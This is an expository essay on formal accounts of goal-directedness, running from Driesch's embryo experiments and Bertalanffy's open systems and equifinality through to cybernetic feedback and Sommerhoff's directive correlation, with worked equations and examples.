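# Formal accounts of goal-directedness: describing apparently purposeful systems without appeal to purpose

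## The question and the concepts it needs

Biologists and philosophers call a system goal-directed when it tends to reach or keep a certain outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. The term covers a tadpole turning into a frog, a body holding its temperature, a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched and, on many accounts, a thermostat. All of these look purposeful, though only some involve a mind. Teleology, the traditional way to make sense of them, explains a thing or process by the end it serves. Many working scientists still regard such explanations as indispensable, as Matthew Tugby observes in *Teleology* (2024), although students often learn that Descartes and others expelled teleology from science in the seventeenth century.

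In 1891 the German zoologist Hans Driesch reported that when one cell of a two-cell sea urchin embryo survived without the other, it grew into a small but whole larva. He had expected half a larva. Later work convinced him that pieces of many sizes, from many parts of an embryo, could also form whole larvae, and that no physical mechanism could explain this.

Driesch used "machine" to mean any arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a typical effect because of how the parts lie in space. He argued that if such a machine builds the larva, then every piece of the embryo that can grow into a whole larva must contain the complete machine. But the pieces overlap, and the experimenter can cut almost anywhere, so the same bit of embryo would have to serve as a different component in each of an unlimited number of machines. No machine survives having its parts removed or shuffled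 at will, so Driesch concluded that something other than physics and chemistry directs development. He called it entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, Aristotle held that the end of an organism's development is a property inherent in the organism. Vitalism is the belief that life depends on a non-physical agent like Driesch's entelechy.

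This argument by elimination works only if its list of alternatives is complete. Driesch considered external stimuli, the breakdown of a complex chemical compound, and a machine with its parts laid out in space. He left out a rule of change that holds equally at every point of the embryo, which would stay the same if the embryo were cut in two.

### Three questions

Disputes about cases like Driesch's tend to mix three separate questions. The first is whether a scientist can describe what the embryo does, including what it does after a cut, without mentioning a purpose. The second is whether "goal-directed" can be defined without appeal to purpose, in a way that includes the embryo and excludes a falling stone. The third is whether purposes explain or cause anything, or whether ordinary causes are enough.

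Describing a goal-directed system without mentioning purposes does not define goal-directedness. Bedau opens *Goal-directed systems and the good* with a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which we readily count as goal-directed, and a pendulum returning to rest, which we do not. Physicists describe the pendulum without mentioning purposes. Even if biologists one day did the same for the woodpecker, we would still have to say what the woodpecker has that the pendulum lacks.

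A complete physical description also does not show that goals explain nothing. Babcock and McShea (2022), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, argue that teleology is consistent with physical determinism, and that much of scientists' aversion to it comes from an ancient habit of treating the two as rivals. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel held that scientists may talk freely of goals because they could in principle replace that talk with talk of mechanisms. Tugby rejects this reduction and takes teleological properties to be real features of the world, grounded in the powers of things. Nagel and Tugby could accept the same equations for an embryo and still disagree. Driesch, by contrast, denied that any account in terms of physical and chemical causes was possible.

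### A tank with a leak

The language for a purpose-free description comes from the theory of dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule for how the state changes. Take a tank with a tap running into it and a leak in its floor. The state is whatever one must know about the tank now in order to work out what it will do next, and here a single number will do: the volume V of water, in litres. Suppose the tap adds 5 litres a minute, and the leak drains water at a rate of one tenth of the contents per minute. Then

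dV/dt = 5 − 0.1V

This is a differential equation. The left side is the rate at which the volume changes, and the right side gives that rate for each volume the tank might hold. Following the equation forward in time from a starting volume gives a trajectory, the succession of states the tank passes through.

At 50 litres the leak exactly matches the tap and the rate of change is zero. A state with this property is a fixed point. What happens near it follows from solving the equation:

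V(t) = 50 + (V₀ − 50)e^(−0.1t)

Here V₀ is the starting volume and t is the time in minutes. The gap between the actual volume and 50 litres halves about every seven minutes, whatever its size and whether the volume is above or below 50. An empty tank fills towards 50 litres, and a tank holding 80 drains towards it. If someone adds 10 litres, about 5 of them are gone seven minutes later.

A fixed point is stable if the state stays close to it after a small push. A pencil balanced on its tip is at an unstable fixed point. The tank's volume not only stays close to 50 litres after a small push but returns to it, which makes 50 litres an attractor. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in. The set can be a cycle, as with a steady heartbeat. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up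 in that attractor. For the tank, this is every volume from zero upwards, assuming the walls are high enough.

Other systems have several attractors, and where they end up depends on where they start. The equation dx/dt = x − x³ has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. Every positive starting value leads to 1 and every negative one to −1, while a system exactly at 0 stays there until something disturbs it. So there are two basins, with 0 as the border between them. A small change in the starting value changes the outcome only if it crosses that border.

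The tank is an open system, meaning that it exchanges matter with its surroundings. Its volume of 50 litres is a steady state, a constant condition that a continuing flow maintains. Every minute, 5 litres enter and 5 leave, so the volume stays the same. If the tap is turned off, the level sinks. Two tanks that a pipe connects only to each other form a closed system. Water runs from the fuller tank to the emptier one until the levels match, and then the flow stops for good. That resting condition is an equilibrium, and it needs no flow to maintain it. A steady state and an equilibrium can look identical to someone watching only the water level.

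No term in the tank's equation stands for a target. The 50 litres is the tap's flow per minute divided by the fraction of the contents that leaks out per minute. If the leak widens to drain a fifth of the contents per minute, the tank settles at 25 litres and does not return to 50. The tank reaches the same outcome from many starting points and recovers from disturbances, yet few people would say it has a goal. The embryo may differ from the tank in kind, or it may only need more equations, and the mathematics of attractors is compatible with either answer.

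### Ends that lie in the future

Teleological explanations also seem to require backward causation. Suppose someone says that the half-embryo closed up into a sphere in order to become a whole larva. The closing up happened before the larva existed, so if the larva explains it, a later event appears to cause an earlier one. Some philosophers allow that backward causation is possible, but hardly any think it actually happens. The tank example avoids this problem because the rate of change at any moment depends only on the volume at that moment.

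Tugby replies that a knife has the function of cutting even if it stays in a drawer and never cuts anything, in which case there is no future cutting that could act as a cause in the present. Samir Okasha (2022) makes a related point in *Goal Attributions in Biology* with the example of a salmon that may be heading for its home stream although the stream has dried up. Whatever makes it true that the salmon has this goal must therefore be something about the salmon now.

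The reply works, but it raises another difficulty. If a goal depends on how things are now, some present feature of the system has to pick out an outcome that may never happen. In a person planning a journey, the obvious candidate is an intention, which exists before the journey does. An embryo has no intentions, and theories of goal-directedness differ largely in what they propose instead.

### Goals and functions

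Goals differ from biological functions, although the two often coincide. On the standard account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Almost any kind of trait can have a function in this sense, but only traits that are activities, behaviours or processes can have goals. Okasha remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. When a behaviour has a goal, the organism has that goal too, whereas a behaviour's function need not be a function of the organism. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, for example, that is also the swallow's goal in flying south.

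The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of a behaviour can differ from its function. Freshwater plankton change their depth through the day. Wright took the goal of this movement to be a roughly constant intensity of light, which an experimenter can check by moving an artificial lamp. He wrote that the function was to keep the supply of oxygen constant, as oxygen levels normally vary with sunlight.

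Light is the main cue to which the plankton respond, but Okasha points out that the benefit selection favoured was probably escape from predators, not oxygen. The example still shows that a function can merely accompany the goal. Wright also said that a function can be a further consequence of reaching the goal, but Okasha disagrees. Suppose a behaviour b brings about a goal g, which brings about a benefit c. If c helps the animal to survive and reproduce, then so does g, because g is how the animal gets c. Biologists who call c "the" function are choosing a convenient point in a causal chain, and they could have chosen g.

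The plankton may be a less clear example than either philosopher needs. If dim water is safer because hunters cannot see their prey in it, then the light level is a step towards safety, and by Okasha's own argument the goal and the function could be the same. The distinction still holds, because claims about goals and claims about functions need different evidence. The lamp can show what the plankton respond to today, but not which of their ancestors left more offspring, or why. Philosophers also disagree about which notion is more basic. Tugby argues that functions depend on goals, so that a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to.

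### Teleonomy and the evolved program

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" so that his colleagues could call organisms goal-directed without suggesting that evolution follows a plan. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later narrowed its meaning. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) writes that a teleonomic process "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program", by which he means coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. The obvious example is the set of instructions that natural selection has built up in an animal's DNA. Mayr also allows for "open" programs, which experience completes. For example, a gosling inherits the tendency to follow a parent but has to learn which object to follow. Because the program is a material thing that exists before the process begins, the goal does not lie in the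 future, and the explanation involves no backward causation. Mayr uses the word "teleomatic" for processes such as the cooling of iron or the fall of a stone, which reach an end point through natural laws alone and, in his view, have no goal.

Nagel objected to this account in lectures he gave in 1977. He argued that the knee-jerk reflex is as programmed as anything in the body, yet does not seem to be directed at a goal. Mayr answers that some reflexes are clearly teleonomic, such as the blink that shields the eye, and that the knee jerk may be a mere by-product of how certain nerves work. This answer concedes part of Nagel's point, because it sorts reflexes by their usefulness rather than by whether a program controls them. Nagel also argued that consistently excluding automatic processes would exclude clocks, which Mayr had wanted to include. By 1992 Mayr had stopped counting human artefacts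 as truly teleonomic, so this objection no longer applied. Patrick Suppes (2012) records a further complaint in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, that the contrast between open and closed programs is clear enough as an idea but very hard to apply in practice.

Nagel's main objection was that nobody sees the program. People judge whether a process is goal-directed by watching it, so he concluded that the term's meaning must lie in the behaviour. Suppes agreed in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*. Okasha disagrees, and his argument is stronger. He points out that Nagel confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how observers can tell that it is. People could identify gold long before they knew about atomic numbers, even though its atomic number is what makes it gold.

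Okasha nevertheless thinks the program view fails for biological reasons. Genes matter in every process on Mayr's list, but which genes are active often depends on triggers from the environment. This fits badly with a fixed set of instructions that starts and steers the process, so "program" is at best a metaphor. Driesch's embryo illustrates both the appeal of the idea and its limits. Each cell carries a full copy of the genome, so something is complete in every part, which Driesch had thought absurd. But a cell carries the same copy whether or not its partner is attached, so the genome alone cannot explain why the cell makes half a larva with the partner and a whole one without it.

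Okasha thinks the idea behind the metaphor might be worth keeping. On this idea, a goal-directed system contains an inner state that represents the outcome and helps to bring it about. Some animal behaviour works this way, because the animal compares a represented state with the actual one and acts to remove the difference. It is much more doubtful that anything in an embryo represents the adult. Okasha concludes that if no shared inner mechanism is found, the things people call goal-directed do not form a natural kind.

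## Bertalanffy: ends as steady states of open systems

The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1901–1972) proposed to find the end of a process in the equation that describes it, so that neither a program nor an inner image of the outcome would be needed. He was strongly influenced by Driesch. *Ludwig von Bertalanffy's Organismic View on the Theory of Evolution* (Drack, 2015) describes how he credited Driesch with bringing the idea of wholeness into science and with the most consistent critique of mechanism, but regarded entelechy as a step out of science. Bertalanffy developed his own answer in a theory of animal growth, published in 1934, a paper on the organism as an open system in 1940, and an outline of a "general system theory", meant to hold for systems of any kind, which he published in several versions between 1945 and 1950. *General System Theory* (Bertalanffy, 1968) brought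 this work together.

Bertalanffy classed organisms as open systems in a steady state, or a nearly steady one, since they also grow and age. An organism keeps its composition roughly constant while continually replacing its material. He reports that the proteins of a human body have a turnover time of not much more than a hundred days. A chemical reaction at equilibrium also has a constant composition, but he thought the likeness misleading because a sealed vessel at equilibrium can do no work, while an organism works all the time. He argued that much of what looks like purpose in organisms would appear in any open system in a steady state.

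### The final length in the growth formula

In Bertalanffy's theory an animal's length l at time t follows

l = l* − (l* − l₀)e^(−kt)

where l₀ is the starting length, l* the final length and k a constant. On its face, the formula makes the length of a young animal depend on a length it has yet to reach. But Bertalanffy derived it from a law that mentions only the present:

dl/dt = E − kl

Here E stands for the building up of the body and kl for its breaking down. Growth stops when the two balance, which happens at the length E/k, so l* is simply E/k. Now let u be the length still to be gained, l* − l. Because l* does not change, u falls exactly as fast as l rises:

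du/dt = −(E − kl) = −k(E/k − l) = −ku

A quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to its size decays exponentially, so u = u₀e^(−kt). Substituting l* − l for u and l* − l₀ for u₀ gives the growth formula.

One can rewrite the law of growth the same way. Since E equals kl*, it becomes dl/dt = k(l* − l), and growth now seems to depend on the distance to a goal. If E is 10 centimetres a year and k is 0.1 per year, the final length is 100 centimetres. For an animal 40 centimetres long, the original law gives a growth rate of 10 − 4 = 6 centimetres a year, and the rewritten law gives the same rate, 0.1 × 60 = 6.

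Bertalanffy showed that any system approaching a steady state can be described with this change of variables, which makes it seem to "aim" at a future condition. He had once defined finality as dependence on the future, and critics raised the problem of backward causation. In the book he keeps the wording as a sometimes useful way to express a fact about ordinary causes. He thought such wording had also misled Maupertuis and Euler, who saw the minimum principles of mechanics as evidence of a wise creator. A mathematical minimum looks like thrift only when the minimized quantity has a human-sounding name such as "work".

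Because the two formulas are equivalent, the mathematics alone cannot establish which one describes the causes. Bertalanffy prefers the one with E and k on the grounds that one must know the differential equation before one can work out the final length, l*. This is not quite true, since he could estimate l* from his own data without measuring E separately. For the sturgeon *Acipenser stellatus*, he used a final length of 201.1 centimetres and a k of about 0.06 per year. The formula gives 96.2 centimetres for the tenth year and 150.0 for the twenty-second, against observed lengths of 95.3 and 152.0. The table ends there, and no fish in it had reached the final length he used.

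A better reason for the preference is that nobody can change the final length except by changing E or k. If E fell by half, for example, the final length would fall by half too.

### Final weight, and what fixes it

Behind the length formula stands a hypothesis about metabolism. Bertalanffy assumed that many animals build up their bodies in proportion to a surface, such as that of the gut, and break them down in proportion to their whole weight w:

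dw/dt = ηS − κw

In this equation S is the surface, and η and κ are constants. If the animal keeps its shape as it grows, S is proportional to w^(2/3). In units where w = l³ and S = l², dw/dt = 3l² dl/dt, and dividing the equation by 3l² gives dl/dt = η/3 − (κ/3)l. This is the length law again, with E = η/3 and k = κ/3. The animal's final weight is therefore (E/k)³, whatever it weighed at the start, and doubling E would make it eight times as heavy.

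Bertalanffy illustrates this with rats that stopped growing on the fiftieth day because of a vitamin deficiency. Once they had a normal diet again, they reached the normal final weight, but later. The equation accounts for this because the growth rate depends on the animal's present size and not on its age, so a delayed rat can resume the curve where it left off. But this works only if the deficiency caused no lasting damage that changed E or k. If it had, the rat would have ended up lighter, and the equation with its new constants would have described that outcome just as well, since nothing in it makes one final weight the proper one.

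The constants seem to measure something real. In 1938 Bertalanffy calculated from growth curves that a rat breaks down about 4.5 per cent of its protein every day. At the time, estimates based on the nitrogen that rats excrete were below 0.3 per cent. In 1949 experiments with isotope tracers gave 4 per cent. For humans he had calculated 1.165 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day, and the tracer experiments gave 1.3.

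Bertalanffy nevertheless called the theory a "first crude model". One critic pointed out that the relation between metabolism and size in snails shifts with the seasons, and another that he had published too few cases to support his generalisations. He replied that the snails' growth also varies with the seasons, as the theory predicts.

The theory also covers some animals without predicting a final size for them. In insect larvae and some land snails, building up increases in proportion to weight instead of surface, and the equation becomes dw/dt = (η − κ)w. A larva that follows this equation grows exponentially until metamorphosis. It has no steady state to approach, so whatever makes the adults of one species similar in size must lie in the timing of metamorphosis, which the equation does not describe.

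### Kinds of finality

Bertalanffy believed that much of the confusion about purpose in biology came from using one name for different things, and he classified them. He used "static teleology", or fitness, for an arrangement that is useful for something, as fur is for keeping warm and thorns are for keeping cattle away. This is close to a function in the sense used in the previous section. Everything else in his classification is "dynamic teleology", which concerns the direction that processes take.

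In the weakest case, a process moves towards a final state, and one can write its present behaviour as if it depended on that state. The change of variables shows that this is true of every system that settles down. In other cases a structure channels the process towards a result, as the heart does in pumping blood. Bertalanffy put machines in this group, along with the feedback mechanisms that hold body temperature steady. Another case is equifinality, which means reaching the same final state from different initial conditions and by different routes. He reserved "true finality" for behaviour guided by foresight of a goal, which he considered characteristic of human beings and linked to the evolution of language and concepts.

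Bertalanffy used these distinctions to argue that vitalism wrongly explains structural direction and equifinality by foresight, as if an embryo or an insect had superhuman intelligence. According to Drack, he accepted talk of ends when biologists describe an organism, because finding out what a thorn is good for adds to knowledge, but not when they explain how its parts and processes come to preserve the whole. He thought natural selection could presumably account for simple fitness, but found it much less plausible as the origin of complicated feedback systems.

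The items on the list overlap. The growing rat moves towards a final state and is also equifinal, as is the leaking tank from the previous section, which settles at 50 litres however much water it held at first. Bertalanffy listed equifinality separately because he believed that it distinguishes open systems from closed ones, and therefore living things from most of what physics had studied. He tried to prove this in his 1940 paper.

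### Two theorems

Bertalanffy defines equifinality formally for a system described by quantities Q₁, Q₂ and so on, which may vary over space and time. The system is equifinal in some of these quantities if one can change the initial conditions without changing the values that those quantities approach as time goes to infinity. A system can therefore be equifinal in some quantities but not in others.

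For an open system, each quantity changes through transport and through production:

∂Q/∂t = T + P

T is the net rate at which a substance is transported into a given place, and P is the net rate at which reactions there produce it. Bertalanffy considers the case in which T and P are linear, meaning that they contain no squares or products of the quantities, and the rule itself does not change over time. The solution may then consist of a constant part and a part that fades away. He argues that the initial conditions appear only in the fading part, and concludes that if an open system "of the kind discussed" attains a steady state, that state does not depend on where the system began. He adds that a general proof is difficult because there is no general test for whether a steady state exists.

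His simplest example is a substance that flows in at a constant rate E and reacts away in proportion to the amount present:

dQ/dt = E − kQ

This is the growth law with a different letter, and the leaking tank obeys it too, so Q approaches E/k exponentially. Let E be 10 and k be 2, so that the steady state is 5. Start one vessel at 0 and another at 20:

| Time | Starting from 0 | Starting from 20 | Difference |
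|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 4.32 | 7.03 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 4.91 | 5.27 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 4.99 | 5.04 | 0.05 |

The difference between the vessels shrinks as 20e^(−2t), which does not depend on E. The inflow determines where both vessels end up, but the loss term alone makes them converge. With no inflow, they would converge on zero at the same speed.

Bertalanffy also worked through a system with three substances, in which the first enters from outside, converts reversibly into the second, and breaks down into the third, which leaves. The steady-state concentrations depend on the rate constants and the outside supply, but not on the starting concentrations. Their ratio depends only on the rate constants. He used the same system to show how a steady state can partly compensate for a disturbance.

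The theorem about closed systems rests on conservation. In a closed system, some function of the quantities, such as the total mass, keeps its initial value. If the system settles down, its final values must add up to the total it started with. Starting with a different total must therefore change at least one final value, so a closed system cannot be equifinal in all its quantities.

### What the theorems leave out

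The proof about closed systems is sound, but Bertalanffy claims more elsewhere in the book than it establishes. He introduces equifinality to general readers by writing that initial conditions determine the final state of any closed system, and gives the planets and chemical equilibrium as examples. But the planets do not settle into a final state, and chemical equilibrium depends on initial conditions only through the quantities the reaction conserves.

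Take a sealed vessel in which substance A turns into B at a rate equal to the amount of A, while B turns back into A at three times the amount of B. With a total amount M, the amount of B is M − A, so

dA/dt = 3(M − A) − A = 3M − 4A

If M is 12, the vessel ends with 9 units of A and 3 of B, whether it began with pure A, pure B or any mixture. If M is 20, it ends with 15 and 5. Among starting states with the same total, the closed vessel is as equifinal as an open one. The same equation describes both, with 3M in place of E and 4 in place of k for the closed vessel. The only difference is that the closed vessel's constant term comes from the initial filling instead of a continuing supply.

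This example also exposes a gap in the argument about open systems. The solution for A has a constant part, 3M/4, and a part that fades away, as Bertalanffy requires, yet the constant part depends on how much material the vessel held at the start. Equifinality therefore also requires that the constant part not depend on the initial conditions, and openness does not ensure this. If a nutrient flows through a vessel while the enzyme that breaks it down stays inside, the system is open, but its steady state depends on how much enzyme was there at the beginning. Conversely, a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the same point, even though it exchanges no matter with its surroundings. Equifinality depends on whether the system conserves some quantity that affects the outcome.

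Several attractors cause a further failure. Plotted against Q, the rate E − kQ is a straight line that crosses zero once, so there is only one place to settle. Other rates cross zero more often. Consider

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.3)

which could describe a population that dies out when it becomes too sparse, with x as its size relative to the largest the habitat can support. Bertalanffy himself counted populations as open systems, since individuals enter them by birth and immigration and leave by death and emigration. The rate is zero at 0, 0.3 and 1. Between 0 and 0.3 it is negative, so a population starting at 0.29 dwindles to nothing. Between 0.3 and 1 it is positive, so one starting at 0.31 grows to 1. Above 1 it is negative again, and the population shrinks back to 1. Both outcomes are steady states of the same open system under the same conditions, and the start decides between them.

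Bertalanffy knew that such cases were common. In the outline of general system theory he notes that a system generally has several stationary states, some stable and some not, and in the 1940 paper he says that the rates will generally be non-linear. His theorem holds only because the words "of the kind discussed" limit its scope. He drops them in other chapters, where he says that open systems that attain a steady state "must show equifinality". He also set aside systems whose behaviour depends on their past as well as their present state, as when a piece of iron stays magnetised after the magnet is removed.

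A weaker claim still holds, that a system starting close enough to a stable steady state will return to it. Near a steady state, one can usually approximate the equations by linear ones, whose solutions are sums of terms of the form e^(λt). Bertalanffy gives the standard test for stability, which is that every λ must be negative, or have a negative real part when complex, so that the terms die away. Equifinality then holds within a basin of attraction, and how much it explains depends on the basin's size. Open systems may have wide or narrow basins, and Bertalanffy's mathematics does not show that the basin for a normal sea urchin includes half an embryo.

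### How far this answers Driesch

Bertalanffy cites Driesch's larvae as his leading case of equifinality, and adds that two eggs fused together can also produce one normal sea urchin. Even the simplest worked example, a vessel with an inflow and a reaction, reaches the same outcome from many starting conditions. Doing so therefore does not violate the laws of physics, contrary to Driesch's inference that no physical process could do it.

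As an account of the embryo, the comparison is much weaker. Starting a vessel at 0 or at 20 changes the amount of a substance but not the equation, whereas cutting an embryo in two removes cells, creates new surfaces, and may also change the equation. To apply the theorem, one has to assume that the half-embryo follows the same rule with the same constants as the whole, which is what needs explaining. Driesch's half-embryo also became a small larva with normal proportions, so by Bertalanffy's definition it was equifinal in its proportions but not in its amounts. Likewise, the sealed vessel with half the material settles at half the amounts and keeps the ratio of three to one.

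Bertalanffy conceded much of this. He wrote that general considerations cannot explain a specific phenomenon without knowledge of its special conditions. He called the development of form the greatest problem in biology and "remote from exact theory". Drack reports that he also thought it impossible to derive a three-dimensional form from concentrations alone.

Bertalanffy argued that a process he called progressive mechanization further limits equifinality. In an early embryo, every part influences the others. Coefficients in his equations express the strength of these influences, and he supposed that many of them shrink towards zero as the embryo develops. Each region then develops independently into a particular organ, and the others no longer compensate if one is lost. The embryo becomes more efficient and complex but loses the ability to regulate itself as a whole. This fits the observation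 that young embryos recover from injuries that older ones do not.

This idea is hard to reconcile with his theorem, however. Ten separate vessels that each obey dQ/dt = E − kQ have no influence on one another, yet each returns to its steady state after someone changes its contents. They are equifinal even though, in Bertalanffy's terms, they are completely mechanized. But they cannot make up for a vessel that someone removes. Replacing a lost part requires the parts to interact, while equifinality as he defined it does not. Driesch's embryos were equifinal and could also replace lost parts.

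### Machines and feedback

Bertalanffy had three doubts about treating an organism as a machine. Machines need makers, and he was not convinced that Darwinian theory had fully explained where living machines come from. He also doubted that anyone could program a machine to repair itself after an unlimited variety of disturbances, because the number of steps might exceed the number of particles in the universe. Finally, an organism continually breaks down and rebuilds the structures that are supposed to direct its processes. He concluded that its order must lie primarily in the processes.

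Bertalanffy's argument about disturbances is the least convincing. It would count against a machine that needed a separate instruction for each kind of damage, but in his own equation one rule handles indefinitely many changes. The vessel returns to 5 after any change in its contents, whatever the cause, just as a thermostat responds to a cold room regardless of why it is cold. His point about turnover is stronger, since it applies to any explanation that assumes a fixed structure without explaining what maintains it.

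These doubts shaped his attitude to cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. Its basic model is feedback, in which information about the result of an action is used to adjust the action. Drack and Pouvreau (2015), in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy’s “General Systemology”*, trace Bertalanffy's objections to a 1951 critique, in which he argued that the most basic regulations, which he called primary, arise from interaction within the whole system. He classed feedback among the secondary regulations, which depend on fixed, machine-like arrangements that form later in both individual development and evolution. He wrote that one can get from a general dynamic system to a machine by adding constraints, but not the other way round, and so he considered cybernetics a part of general system theory.

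Bertalanffy also distinguished organisms from feedback devices by what they take in. An organism takes in matter and energy and can use them to build up order, while a feedback device, as he describes it, takes in information but has no metabolism. This fairly describes what the two theories omit from their models, though real thermostats use electricity and real animals have nerves. He later granted that either theory could describe some of the same phenomena.

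The boundary is less firm than Bertalanffy made it. Drack and Pouvreau point out that his differential equations already contain feedback in the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's sense of the word. In the vessel with E = 10 and k = 2, an excess of the substance speeds up its removal, and a shortage slows it down. A deviation thus causes a change that reduces it, which is all that negative feedback requires in its broadest sense. The remaining difference is in how the systems are built. A thermostat has one component that registers the temperature and another that acts on the heating, while no separate part of the vessel registers how much of the substance it holds.

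## Goals as patterns of correction, from cybernetics to Nagel

Bertalanffy gave feedback a secondary place in his theory, but others used it to define goal-directedness. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow used "teleological" to mean only "controlled by negative feedback". Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, which would use tracking data to calculate where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Over the next two decades, the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed the idea into a general account in which a system's goal is the outcome its corrections converge on.

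### A classification of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues studied an object only through its input and output, meaning the outside events that change it and the changes it makes in its surroundings. They left out its inner structure, so that they could describe animals and machines in the same terms. They counted any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings as behaviour, and then divided this very broad class step by step:

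| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy of its output? | Active | Passive, like a thrown object |
| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful | Purposeless, like a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on? | Teleological, like a target-seeking torpedo | Non-teleological, like a snake's strike |
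| Does the object act on where the goal is going to be? | Predictive, like a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive, like an amoeba following a stimulus |

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow ranked predictive behaviour by the number of paths the system has to predict. A cat running to intercept a mouse predicts one path, the mouse's. A person throwing a stone at a moving target predicts two, the target's and the stone's. An anti-aircraft predictor also has to predict two, the aircraft's and the shell's.

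"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. The behaviour of a torpedo that homes in on a ship is therefore purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A gun's behaviour is not purposeful either, since one can fire it at random.

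In negative feedback, behaviour is controlled by the error, which is the gap between the present state and the goal. Suppose a torpedo points 8 degrees to the right of a ship, and at each step turns back by g times its error. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − g. If g is 0.5, the errors are 8, 4, 2, 1. If g is 1.5, the torpedo overshoots every time, but the errors still shrink, as 8, −4, 2, −1. If g is 2.5, the errors are 8, −12, 18, −27, and the torpedo swings wider at each step.

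Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this last kind of failure, which they attributed to insufficient damping, with the effects of cerebellar disease. A patient who lifts a glass of water makes larger and larger swings as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Behaviour can be teleological by their definition without converging on anything, as the torpedo's is when g is 2.5, because the error still controls every turn.

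The 1943 definition did not remove purpose either. It measures error from "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so someone has to identify the purpose before there is an error to measure. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague, and defended the concept by appeal to voluntary action. They argued that a person who decides to drink selects the purpose of bringing the glass to the mouth, not a sequence of muscle contractions, and they called this purpose a physiological fact. That may be true of people, but it does not explain how to identify the purpose of a torpedo.

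A snake strikes too quickly for its eyes to guide the movement once it has begun, so Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the strike as purposeful but not teleological. But they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They could reconcile the two statements only by requiring signals from the goal "at some time", which includes the snake's view of the frog before it strikes. Okasha reports that Mayr thought feedback often helps a process reach its end point despite disturbances, but only makes the process more precise. Mayr considered the mechanism that starts the process essential, and identified this mechanism with the program.

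### Sommerhoff's matched pairs

Sommerhoff (1950), in *Analytical Biology*, defined a relation called directive correlation that covers both the torpedo and the snake without mentioning feedback or a program. It connects a response and a roughly simultaneous state of the environment with a later outcome and an earlier variable, which he called the coenetic variable, from the Greek for "common". The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to the outcome, if two conditions hold. First, within some range, a change in the coenetic variable would change both the environment and the response. Second, the pairs of environment and response that arise in this way all lead to the outcome, while mismatched pairs do not.

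Take a heated room whose temperature is simply the outside temperature plus whatever the heating adds, and let the outcome be a room at 20 degrees. The earlier variable is the weather an hour ago. It affects how cold it is outside now, and through an outdoor sensor it also sets the heating. After mild weather the outside temperature is 10 degrees and the heating adds 10. After cold weather the outside temperature is 0 and the heating adds 20. The four possible combinations give these room temperatures:

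| | Heating adds 10 | Heating adds 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees outside | 20 | 30 |
| 0 degrees outside | 10 | 20 |

The matched pairs (10, 10) and (0, 20) both give 20 degrees. The mismatched pair (0, 10) gives 10 degrees, and (10, 20) gives 30. If c is the earlier variable, E(c) the outside temperature it leads to and R(c) the heating it leads to, then directive correlation requires that

E(c) + R(c) = 20

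for every c in the range, and that E(c) + R(c′) is not 20 when c and c′ are different. Here E(c) = c and R(c) = 20 − c meet both requirements. In other cases some other law will combine the environment and the response, but the pattern is the same. It is abstract enough that Ashby restated it in set theory in 1958 and again in 1959, as the entry *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* in the index to his journal records.

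The definition covers what would happen in other conditions as well as what does happen. A heater that always adds 10 degrees also brings a room to 20 on a mild day, so observing that day alone would not distinguish it from the heater with the sensor. But in cold weather it would bring the room only to 10. A heater on a timer might happen to add 20 degrees on exactly the days when it is freezing. The heating would then match the weather, but nothing earlier would have caused both, so the match would be a coincidence rather than a directive correlation.

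For the snake, the earlier variable is the frog's position just before the strike. That position affects where the frog will be a moment later and also, through the snake's eyes, where the snake aims. If the frog had been further to the left, the snake would have struck further to the left. The snake needs no signal from the frog during the strike. Feedback can be seen as a way to produce such matches repeatedly, with each new error acting as the earlier variable for the next correction.

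Directive correlation is always relative to a source of variation. If someone opens a window in the heated room, the outdoor sensor does not detect the change and the room cools. A thermostat inside the room would detect the cooling and respond to it. The correlation also has a limited range. A heater that can add at most 25 degrees, and cannot cool, will keep the room at 20 only when the outside temperature is between −5 and 20.

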